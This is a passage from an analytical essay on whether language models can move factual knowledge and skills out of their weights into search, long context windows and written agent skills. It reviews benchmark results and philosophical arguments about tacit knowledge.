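Training can also make an agent search when it doesn't need to. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning, searched on every question, including those it could have answered from its weights, so a model can evidently learn to search without first losing its knowledge.

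### The experiment that would settle it

All the models in these studies were ordinary ones whose developers had made no attempt to keep facts out. The experiment suggested earlier, which compares models trained with and without a subject such as pharmacology, could choose between the two predictions if both models also had the same training as search agents. They would then take three tests:

1. Direct questions, such as whether simvastatin interacts with grapefruit.
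2. Requests that never say what to look up, such as breakfast ideas for a man who takes simvastatin.
3. The same questions and requests with the right documents supplied.

If the offloaded model did worse than the ordinary model on the first two tests but equally well on the third, it would lack the knowledge needed to search. If it did worse on all three, it would lack the knowledge needed to understand what it read. If it did better on the third, the ordinary model's knowledge would have been hurting its performance. Tracing the queries would show whether the offloaded model had learned to follow evidence or had just started making worse guesses.

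Nobody seems to have done this, but several experiments approximate it. The weakest method is to tell a model not to use what it knows. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions forbid any parametric knowledge beyond basic common sense. That knowledge is still in the weights, though, and can influence the agent's searches. Another method is to choose a less knowledgeable model. Cai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write the final answers in their team of agents because it got only 18.6 percent of the questions right without retrieval, compared with 36.7 percent for DeepSeek. This helped them measure search quality, but models from different companies differ in much more than knowledge.

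Unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop giving certain answers, comes closer to leaving knowledge out of the weights. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), models that had unlearned a set of facts and were then given tools scored 29.8 and 68.6 on two tests of those facts, not far below the original models with tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) reports that giving an agent a persistent memory can also restore access to unlearned facts. These results suggest that a model can search for particular facts it no longer recalls. But unlearning may suppress a fact without erasing it, and it leaves most of the model's background knowledge in place.

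The Cornell models' developers, by contrast, deliberately kept facts out of the weights, but the models can't plan a search and sometimes need a forced lookup to find even a single fact.

### The same facts under invented names

The most informative comparison so far changes the documents instead of the model. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two collections of more than 6,000 documents each. Both describe the same network of facts, but one uses real names and the other replaces them with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, for example, and Toronto becomes Metrovale. A model still knows what a university or a doctoral adviser is, but its memories of particular people and places are useless in the invented world. Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage as:

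KA = P_R − P_S

Without documents, the models scored about 20 on questions that combine several facts when the names were real (P_R) and close to 0 when the names were invented (P_S).

One-step retrieval raised scores with both real and invented names, but it widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between reasoning and retrieval, as a search agent does, narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with the test without documents. When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten documents that included the right ones, the advantage of real names disappeared, and some models did better with invented names.

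Each prediction is therefore partly right. Knowing the names helped the systems find documents but didn't help the models read them, and may even have distracted them a little. But some of the difficulty in finding documents came from the retriever, which used GPT-5-mini to index both collections and found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. A retriever that handled unfamiliar names better might close much of the gap without any change to the model that answers the questions.

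A second task avoids this problem because it has no retriever. The agent starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target about 30 percentage points more often with real names. Letting it also read the pages reduced that advantage by 9.3 points, to about 20. With real names, the agent could use facts that had not yet appeared on any page. In one case, a model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so its page probably links to pages about Brussels. Even when GPT-5-mini could read the pages, 35 percent of its steps mentioned at least one name that had not yet appeared on them.

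This is the best evidence that stored facts help an agent decide where to look, even when it can read everything on the way. But it doesn't measure the offloading gap, because the models had learned to rely on familiar names and then suddenly had to do without them, while an offloaded model would have had all of its training to learn another way of finding things. The agent also had no search box. It could follow links and go back, but it couldn't look up which country an unfamiliar city was in, which is the first thing a model designed to depend on search should learn to do.

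## Whether a long context can replace learned knowledge

A model wouldn't have to guess what to search for if everything it might need were already in its context window. Altman's ideal model, with a trillion tokens of context, would work this way. Several leading models now accept about a million tokens, but English Wikipedia would fill about 3,000 windows of that size, and a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens would fill 1.2 million. Many corpora are larger. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) takes its training text from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages with 3.8 trillion tokens, nearly four times what Altman's window would hold.

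Working memory is another limit. At Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes and a trillion 320 petabytes.

A search system or the user therefore has to choose what goes into the window. A large window allows that choice to be less precise. The agents tested on BrowseComp-Plus saw five extracts of up to 512 tokens after each search, and a million-token window holds about 400 times as much. How much this helps depends on whether the model only has to find a passage in the text, or has to combine many passages or learn an unfamiliar subject.

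### Finding a passage

In the oldest test of long context, called "needle in a haystack", a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. Models already had almost perfect scores in 2025, but the question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, which makes the sentence easy to find.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is harder because the text contains several similar passages. In the version with eight needles, a long conversation might include eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the fifth poem. OpenAI reports these scores, in percent, by length of input:

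| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

These are a developer's own figures, but they are good evidence that the best models can now find a clearly described passage almost anywhere in a million tokens.

In NoLiMa, a test from 2025, the question and the sentence that answers it don't share wording. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the relevant sentence is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." To connect the two, the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. *Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, reports that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge of this kind, and that models do much worse on the test as the text gets longer.

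This is a problem for an offloaded model, which could pass over the right sentence in its context window if its developers had kept facts about museums out of its weights. It could look up Kiasma, but only as part of checking every name in the text.

### Why longer inputs lower scores

A report by Hong and colleagues at Chroma popularised the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it benefits if models handle long contexts poorly. The team tested 18 models available by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept each question the same while adding more text around the answer.

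Scores fell as the text got longer, and fell faster when the question and answer were less similar in meaning. Adding a single misleading sentence, such as one about a professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's, lowered scores further. Oddly, the models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. They received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. One question was how many days had passed between the user attending a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were missing, although the history included them. Letting models reason before answering improved the scores but didn't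 remove the gap between the two versions.

These failures could all come from not finding the right passage, and Astra is now much better at finding it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out that explanation in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and inserted irrelevant essays between the information and the question. To check that the models could still retrieve each problem, they asked them to recite it word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 percent lower than with short inputs.

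Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and scores still fell. Finally, they blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that the only change was the distance between the information and the question. On a task that involves adding three numbers from a list of fifty, Llama's score dropped from 97 to 47 with 30,000 blocked tokens. They connect this to earlier findings that training leaves models with a bias toward information in certain parts of the input.

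The larger commercial models held up better when the filler was blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The table shows Claude losing 67.6 points on MMLU, but it also lists identical Claude scores on two unrelated tests, so some of the Claude numbers are probably mistakes. The study is convincing about small models from 2024 but is only weak evidence about models from late 2026.

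Its remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then answer from the copy alone in a fresh, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of input, this raised the mathematics score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7.

### Combining many passages

In MRCR, the model has to return one passage, however long the text is. Other questions depend on nearly every line, and *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses two tests of this kind. In OOLONG, the model has to put each entry in a long list into a category and then add up or compare the results, so doubling the list doubles the work. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find every pair of entries that meets some condition. A list of n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs, and doubling the list roughly quadruples the work.

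GPT-5 scored 44.0 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens of input. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 with only 32,000 tokens, although the model's window holds 272,000. Window size is therefore a poor guide to how much of the text a model can use at once. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better, but we can't confirm that from their MRCR scores because MRCR doesn't require a model to combine information. Neither OOLONG test includes a model trained on the same entries, so we can't tell whether having them in the weights would help.

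### Learning a new subject

Pharmacology includes concepts and rules as well as individual facts, such as which drugs interact. For a long context to replace training in a subject like this, a model would have to learn the concepts and rules from the supplied text and then apply them.

In 2024, a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) seemed to show that a long context could replace learned knowledge. The model has to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. It receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, which takes up roughly a tenth of a million-token window. Models translated far better with the book than without it, which suggested that they had learned some of the language from it.

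Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's example sentences from its explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences and scored its translations by their overlap with reference translations, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Material supplied | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
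| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The example sentences account for almost all of the improvement. Gemini seems to have matched new sentences to translated ones rather than applied the grammar. Aycock and colleagues also trained a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the examples. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in context. Putting the material in the weights of a small specialised model therefore worked about as well as putting it in the context of a large one. But linguists wrote the grammar for other linguists, not for learners, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was a light model even in 2024, so a current model might get much more out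 of the explanations.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, is a newer and broader test. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The material contains everything a task requires, so the model doesn't need to search. Without the material, models solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. With it, the ten models tested averaged 17.2 percent, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. The inputs average only 10,400 tokens, so the size of the context window doesn't explain the low scores.

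The marking is strict, though, because a model has to meet every requirement of a task, and a task has 16.6 on average. If the requirements were independent, a model with a 92 percent chance of meeting each one would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Some requirements concern the format of the answer, and GPT-5.1 made formatting errors in 35 percent of its failed attempts. A model could therefore score 23.7 percent and still understand most of the material.

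The other errors are more worrying for someone who wants to replace training with material in the context. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55 percent of its failures and misapplied something in 62 percent (one attempt can contain several kinds of error). In the drone example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that wasn't in the manual, but left out the required request for airspace clearance. Models did worst on tasks where they had to work out a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the material. They solved only 11.8 percent of these tasks on average.

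Better prompting hasn't solved the problem of models failing to use information in their context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods gave only limited gains over putting all the material in the prompt. It traced 95.5 percent of about 17,500 requirements to the task or its material, so the models mostly had the information but didn't use it.

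This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models read documents about invented people as well as they read documents about real ones. But their questions required models to connect stated facts, while many tasks in *CL-bench* require a correct procedure or judgment under an unfamiliar system. Models may be good at taking facts from a page but poor at learning a subject from it. Measuring the offloading gap here would also require training a model on the invented laws and manuals and giving it the same tasks.

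### Summaries and recursive reading

If a long input makes a model worse, it may help to show the model less at a time. Search agents that use compaction already do this by summarising their history when the window fills up. Compaction saves space but loses detail. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out why an earlier attempt to fix a program failed. In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

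Zhang and colleagues go further and keep the input out of the window from the start. Their recursive language model works like this:

1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only how long the input is, a short sample of it and instructions for reading the rest.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, search it for words or cut it into pieces.
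3. The code can send each piece to another copy of the model, or to a cheaper one, with its own question. A loop can do this for thousands of pieces.
4. The code stores the replies as variables and combines them. The model sees only short extracts of the results, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has an answer.

For questions about many documents, they gave the systems 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus with 1,000 documents each. All these systems use GPT-5 as the main model:

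| System | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Compaction, which summarises the text to make it fit, worked fairly well on that test, where a few documents contain the answer. It hardly helped on OOLONG, where any line might matter, though the summaries were written by GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, and a better summariser might lose less. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent that could read the input from a file, beat the recursive system on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus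 therefore comes from keeping the text outside the window and reading it with code. Recursion made the biggest difference on OOLONG-Pairs, where the model has to make a very large number of small comparisons.

Adding a second level of recursion can lower accuracy. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the method with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that one level improved accuracy on complex questions but two levels lowered it. Recursion also hurt performance on simple retrieval, and in one case the time to answer rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a Qwen programming model's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. They attribute this to the model's frequent coding errors, which spread to the copies it calls.

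Both compaction and recursive reading keep the supplied knowledge outside the weights, as text that people can read and edit. A small model can also learn recursive reading with little training. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded examples from unrelated tasks improved its scores as a recursive reader by a median of 28 percent. This supports Karpathy's hope that a small core could make good use of outside text.

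But a recursive reader is effectively a search agent that searches its own prompt, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues observed that on BrowseComp-Plus the model often used what it already knew to decide which parts of the text to examine. An offloaded model would have less knowledge to guide that choice. The researchers had also made sure that the 1,000 documents, out of about 100,000 in the full collection, included the evidence, so much of the selection was done before the model began.

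### Updating the weights while reading

Tandon and colleagues let a model learn from its input instead. Their model attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each next token, measures its error and adjusts some of its weights, so that they hold a compressed version of the text that has left the window. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens it makes this update:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

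W is the weights, b is the number of tokens in the batch, and ℓₜ is the error on token t. ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error, and η sets the step size. This update is ordinary training done while someone is using the model. Only a quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of these also has a fixed part that protects what the model learned earlier. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues choose starting weights that will work well after such updates.

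With 3 billion parameters and inputs of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, and processed the input 2.7 times as fast. On the needle tests it failed almost completely. These are the percentages of hidden items that each model found at 128,000 tokens:

| Hidden item | Full attention | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 99 | 6 |
| Number | 86 | 5 |
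| Long random code | 64 | 3 |

The 8,000-token window covers about 6 percent of the input, so the model seems to have found the pass key only when the key was in the window. A version with the same window but no weight updates scored 7 percent. The updates improved the model's predictions but not its recall of exact details, at least in a model this small.

This method temporarily stores knowledge in the model's weights. A developer can remove that knowledge by discarding the updated copy of the model, but can't correct one fact at a time. *SIEVE* (2026) belongs in the same category because it also trains text into a model's weights, and it uses the Kalamang grammar as one of its tests. *Cartridges* (2025) is a borderline case because it turns a long text into a compact learned representation that is separate from the model, but nobody can read or edit that representation like a document.

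### What a long context leaves to search and training

One advantage of a long context over search is that the model doesn't need to write a query for anything already in the window. If the request for a week of breakfasts comes with the leaflet for the father's simvastatin, the model can notice the grapefruit warning without having thought to look for it. It could also connect the papers on blood-thinning and blood-thickening from the earlier example if both were in the window. Astra's MRCR scores suggest that a window of a million tokens is now long enough to make this useful for a contract, a large program or several years of someone's email.

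But a drug's leaflet has to be loaded into the context window before the model can use it. A hospital could load the leaflet for every drug it prescribes to a patient. A general assistant can't load everything that might matter to any user, so it still needs a search system that can identify when the leaflet is needed and retrieve it. A larger window only lets that system include more documents of uncertain relevance, which makes the prompt longer.

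Long context also helps less when an offloaded model lacks a whole subject. With a pharmacology textbook in its context window, the model could probably find the safe dose of a drug. But the results from Kalamang and CL-bench give little reason to expect that it could read the book and then reason like a model trained on the subject. Those results come from models released before 2026, and the ability to learn from context may be improving as quickly as the ability to find a passage. Until someone shows that it is, developers who want a model to understand pharmacology have much better evidence for training it on the subject than for putting a textbook in its context.

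## Whether skills can be moved out of weights as facts can

A fact usually fits in a sentence or two, so it is easy to put in an external store. It is less clear whether a pharmacologist's judgement can be stored this way, and philosophers have disagreed about a similar question since the 1940s.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the examples of knowing that Turin is in Italy and knowing how to play the piano. Ryle's best-known argument for the distinction is a regress. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, people would need a second rule for consulting the first one well, because they have to choose the right rule and see how it applies. They would then need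 a third rule for consulting the second, and so on, and would never start acting. Ryle concluded that knowing how is "logically prior" to knowing that (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*).

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged this view in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of riding would work for you. Norström (2015) objected in *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology* that their account has trouble explaining how people learn technical skills through training. Whoever is right, a cyclist could know that a way of riding works without being able to describe it, and only the description can go into a store of text.

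Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. For example, a new chemist has a written recipe for a reaction, with the amounts, the temperature and the order of the steps. An experienced colleague glances at the flask, sees that the mixture is darkening too early and cools it before it spoils. When asked how she knew, the colleague may only be able to say that it looked wrong.

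The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge by why it stays unwritten. Some is relational: people could write it down but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or never thought to mention it. Some is somatic, or bodily, like riding a bicycle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) summarises his view that the physics of cycling can in principle be fully explained, but people can't compute fast enough to use the rules as they ride. The rest is collective, and people acquire it only by taking part in a community. Collins thinks only this kind can't be captured in written rules. The experienced chemist probably has all three.

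A language model has something like the chemist's judgement when it picks the next step of a proof or identifies a program that will crash. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a technical sense: rules that cause their behaviour but that they never state. Those rules exist only as numbers in the weights. Karpathy's cognitive core requires developers to remove facts from the weights while keeping such skills there. A more ambitious plan would also remove some of the skills and supply them as text.

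### Which documents teach a model to reason

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents a model relies on when it answers a question. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their training text. Removing each document and retraining would take far too long, so they estimated its effect:

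influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the weights, f measures the likelihood the model assigns to its answer, and L is the model's error on document x. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. The result estimates how much more likely the answer would be if the document had counted slightly more in training.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to help with every mathematical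 question of one type, whatever the numbers were. Many of the top documents for slope questions contained a formula or code for calculating slopes.

This suggests that developers could discard many documents that state facts and still keep the ones that teach procedures. But the evidence covers only three types of school mathematics, and the helpful documents demonstrated the same procedure that the question required. If the same is true of other subjects, a model may learn to reason about drugs mainly from documents about drugs. Removing those documents to keep out the facts would then also remove much of the reasoning.

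### Removing memorised text from a finished model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire looked for the division in the weights themselves. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a particular direction. Average curvature is high for directions that help with many texts and low for directions the model uses only to recite one passage, because changing the latter greatly affects that passage but hardly affects anything else.

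They edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model, in three steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the inputs to its feed-forward layers and the sensitivity of its error to their outputs.
2. They split each weight matrix W into components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ. Each component connects a pattern in the layer's input, vⱼ, to a pattern in its output, uᵢ, with strength Cᵢⱼ. Its curvature is λᵢ · μⱼ, where μⱼ is how strongly the text activates the input pattern and λᵢ is how sensitive the error is to the output pattern.
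3. In three of the 32 layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest.

The edited model kept these shares of its original scores:

| Task | Share of score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
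| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The order is close to what Karpathy would hope for. The model mostly stopped reciting passages but kept its logic and reading abilities. Its recall of facts declined less than recitation but more than logic and reading, and rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on well-known relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent.

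Arithmetic is a skill, yet the edit damaged it more than it damaged recall of facts. In one problem, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. Both the original and edited versions worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and set up the correct addition, but the original answered 260 and the edited one 220. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the edited model's mathematics score dropped from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26.

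Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised sums as people memorise times tables, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. If it calculates them, low curvature indicates specialised use, not memorisation, and removing "memorised" components could damage other narrow skills that nobody tested. A calculator can replace lost arithmetic, but there may be no such tool for a specialised skill like reading a chemical spectrum.

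The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back some of the memorised text.

Other experiments disable parts of a network and see which abilities suffer. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), switching off the parts most active in recall lowered recall by 15 percent and reasoning by 2 percent. Doing the same to the parts most active in reasoning lowered reasoning by 14 percent and recall by 3 percent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal, physical and social reasoning use largely separate sets of neurons in six models, so a reasoning core may be several skills rather than one. But in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a similar attempt to separate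 the steps of a logical argument worked fairly well in Qwen3 but not in Llama 3.1, and disabling even randomly chosen components made Mistral's performance collapse.

All of these models had learned facts and skills together. The experiments are good evidence that a trained model can reason about supplied material without some of its stored facts, but they can't show that it could have learned to reason without those facts, which was Goedecke's worry. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing this by training models on abstract procedures before ordinary text. The early training helped, but the models still learned from text full of facts afterwards.

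### Writing skills down

Developers already supply some skills as text. Anthropic introduced a format for this, called agent skills, in October 2025. A skill in this sense is a folder containing instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates and reference files. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), an agent loads a skill in stages:

1. At the start, it receives only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens.
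2. If the description seems relevant to the task, it loads the instructions, which should take up fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. It opens the scripts and other files when it needs them.

Many of these files contain facts as well as skills. One example, from *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), instructs agents to use Hugging Face's new command, "hf", instead of the old "huggingface-cli". Ryle would call knowledge of this change "knowing that" rather than "knowing how".

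*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such files help on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. People with relevant experience supplied the skills, which could not contain the answer to a particular task, and a program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The average gain probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

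The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7 points). Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added less than 1. In the ten tasks that improved most, Li and colleagues found that the useful parts of the skills were working scripts with sensible settings, the quirks of a file format, and conditions that a correct answer must satisfy. These are closer to the chemist's recipe than to her judgement. On 13 tasks, agents did worse with the skills, sometimes because the skills prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked.

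### Skills that models write for themselves

If models could write down what they know how to do, developers could move skills out of the weights without human experts. Li and colleagues had three leading models write skills for each task and then solve it with only those skills. The models did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill file it had written, sometimes writing the skills interfered with the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but written with confidence. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the test showed a loss of only 1.3 points.

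This looks like Polanyi's point about people, but the models were writing instructions for tasks they hadn't yet tried. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, let a model practise first. The agent attempts a task with a draft skill, studies the record of what went wrong, revises the skill and tries again, while a separate reviewer rejects revisions that change nothing useful. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks:

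| Skills supplied | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Written by the model without practice | 42.9 |
| Written by people | 56.4 |
| Revised by the model after practice | 60.7 |

With practice, the model wrote better instructions than the human experts had, so its failure without practice is weak evidence that the skill couldn't be written down. But the method needs a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and it used an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill. Each task also had its own skill, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the instructions to that task, and they might not help with a different one.

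### Small models with instructions

Li and colleagues also report that small models with skills can match larger ones without them. MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9 percent with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7 percent without them. But with the same skills, GLM 5.1 scored 58.4 percent, so its lead over MiniMax M2.7 grew from 14.6 to 23.5 points.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues ran a larger test, with 500 published skills, about 1,000 tasks and 19 set-ups. They conclude that skills narrow the gap between the cheaper and more expensive models in a family. Their scores and those of Li and colleagues allow a direct check for three pairs of models. The table gives the stronger model's lead in points:

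| Pair | SkillsBench, no skills | SkillsBench, skills | Shaposhnikov and colleagues, no skills | Shaposhnikov and colleagues, skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 17.8 | 32.7 | 12.1 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro over DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

In both tests, skills widened the gap for Gemini and DeepSeek and narrowed it for Claude, though Sonnet, while cheaper than Opus, is not a small model. The weakest models gained least. Flash Lite improved by 4.1 points on SkillsBench, and in the larger test NVIDIA's two Nemotron models improved by 5.5 and 8.2 points, compared with 16.2 for Opus 4.8. A model apparently has to be fairly capable already to benefit much from written instructions.

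The larger test also has weaknesses. Its authors work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, and a Claude model marked the results. Half the marks were for following the conventions in the skill file, which a model without the file could only guess. Most models already scored about 80 to 90 percent on completing the task without skills, so skills could improve that score only slightly.

The form of the instructions matters too. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) found that Google's 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models did best with concise skills, while the 27-billion one did best with detailed skills. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), changing the model had a larger effect than changing the skill file. The same paper mentions a study in which a small model did beat a larger one, after its developers improved its skill file over many trial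 runs.

Agents also have to notice that a skill is relevant, much as they have to think of searching for a drug interaction. Shaposhnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their agents that the relevant skills were available. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the skills supplied with a task, but *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that skills help substantially less when agents have to pick them out from irrelevant ones or find them in a collection of 34,000. Agents loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2 percent of the runs that *SkillCore* (2026) examined. Many of those runs may not have needed a skill, but the researchers took the figure as a reason to train general-purpose skills back into the weights. *SKILL0* (2026) does the same by giving a model written skills during training and taking them away afterwards.

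### Whether tacit skill sets a permanent limit

Someone could use Polanyi's point to argue that offloading will always fall short:

1. Some skills are impossible to put into words.
2. An external store holds only words.
3. So those skills have to stay in the weights.

The second premise is too narrow, because a store can also hold code, worked examples and tools. A calculator would have given the edited OLMo model its missing 260. When Gemini translated Kalamang, the example sentences helped far more than the grammar's explanations, so a model can pick up a pattern that nobody has stated as a rule. Fang and colleagues found that retrieval helps more in science and mathematics than in the humanities, which also suggests that stored text can supply more than facts. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) claims that a model with 8 billion parameters can carry out exact procedures without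 error if it only has to choose the inputs to a finished program. The paper seems partly promotional, and the perfect accuracy comes from the program, but it is sensible to divide the work this way.

But using a tool also takes skill. The model has to recognise when a problem needs the program, choose the right inputs and notice when the output makes no sense. The new chemist could buy a sensor that sounds an alarm when the mixture darkens, but would still have to decide whether to cool the flask, wait or start again. More instructions could cover that decision, but applying them would take skill too, which is Ryle's regress again. If Ryle was right, we would expect the weakest models to gain only a little, as they did.

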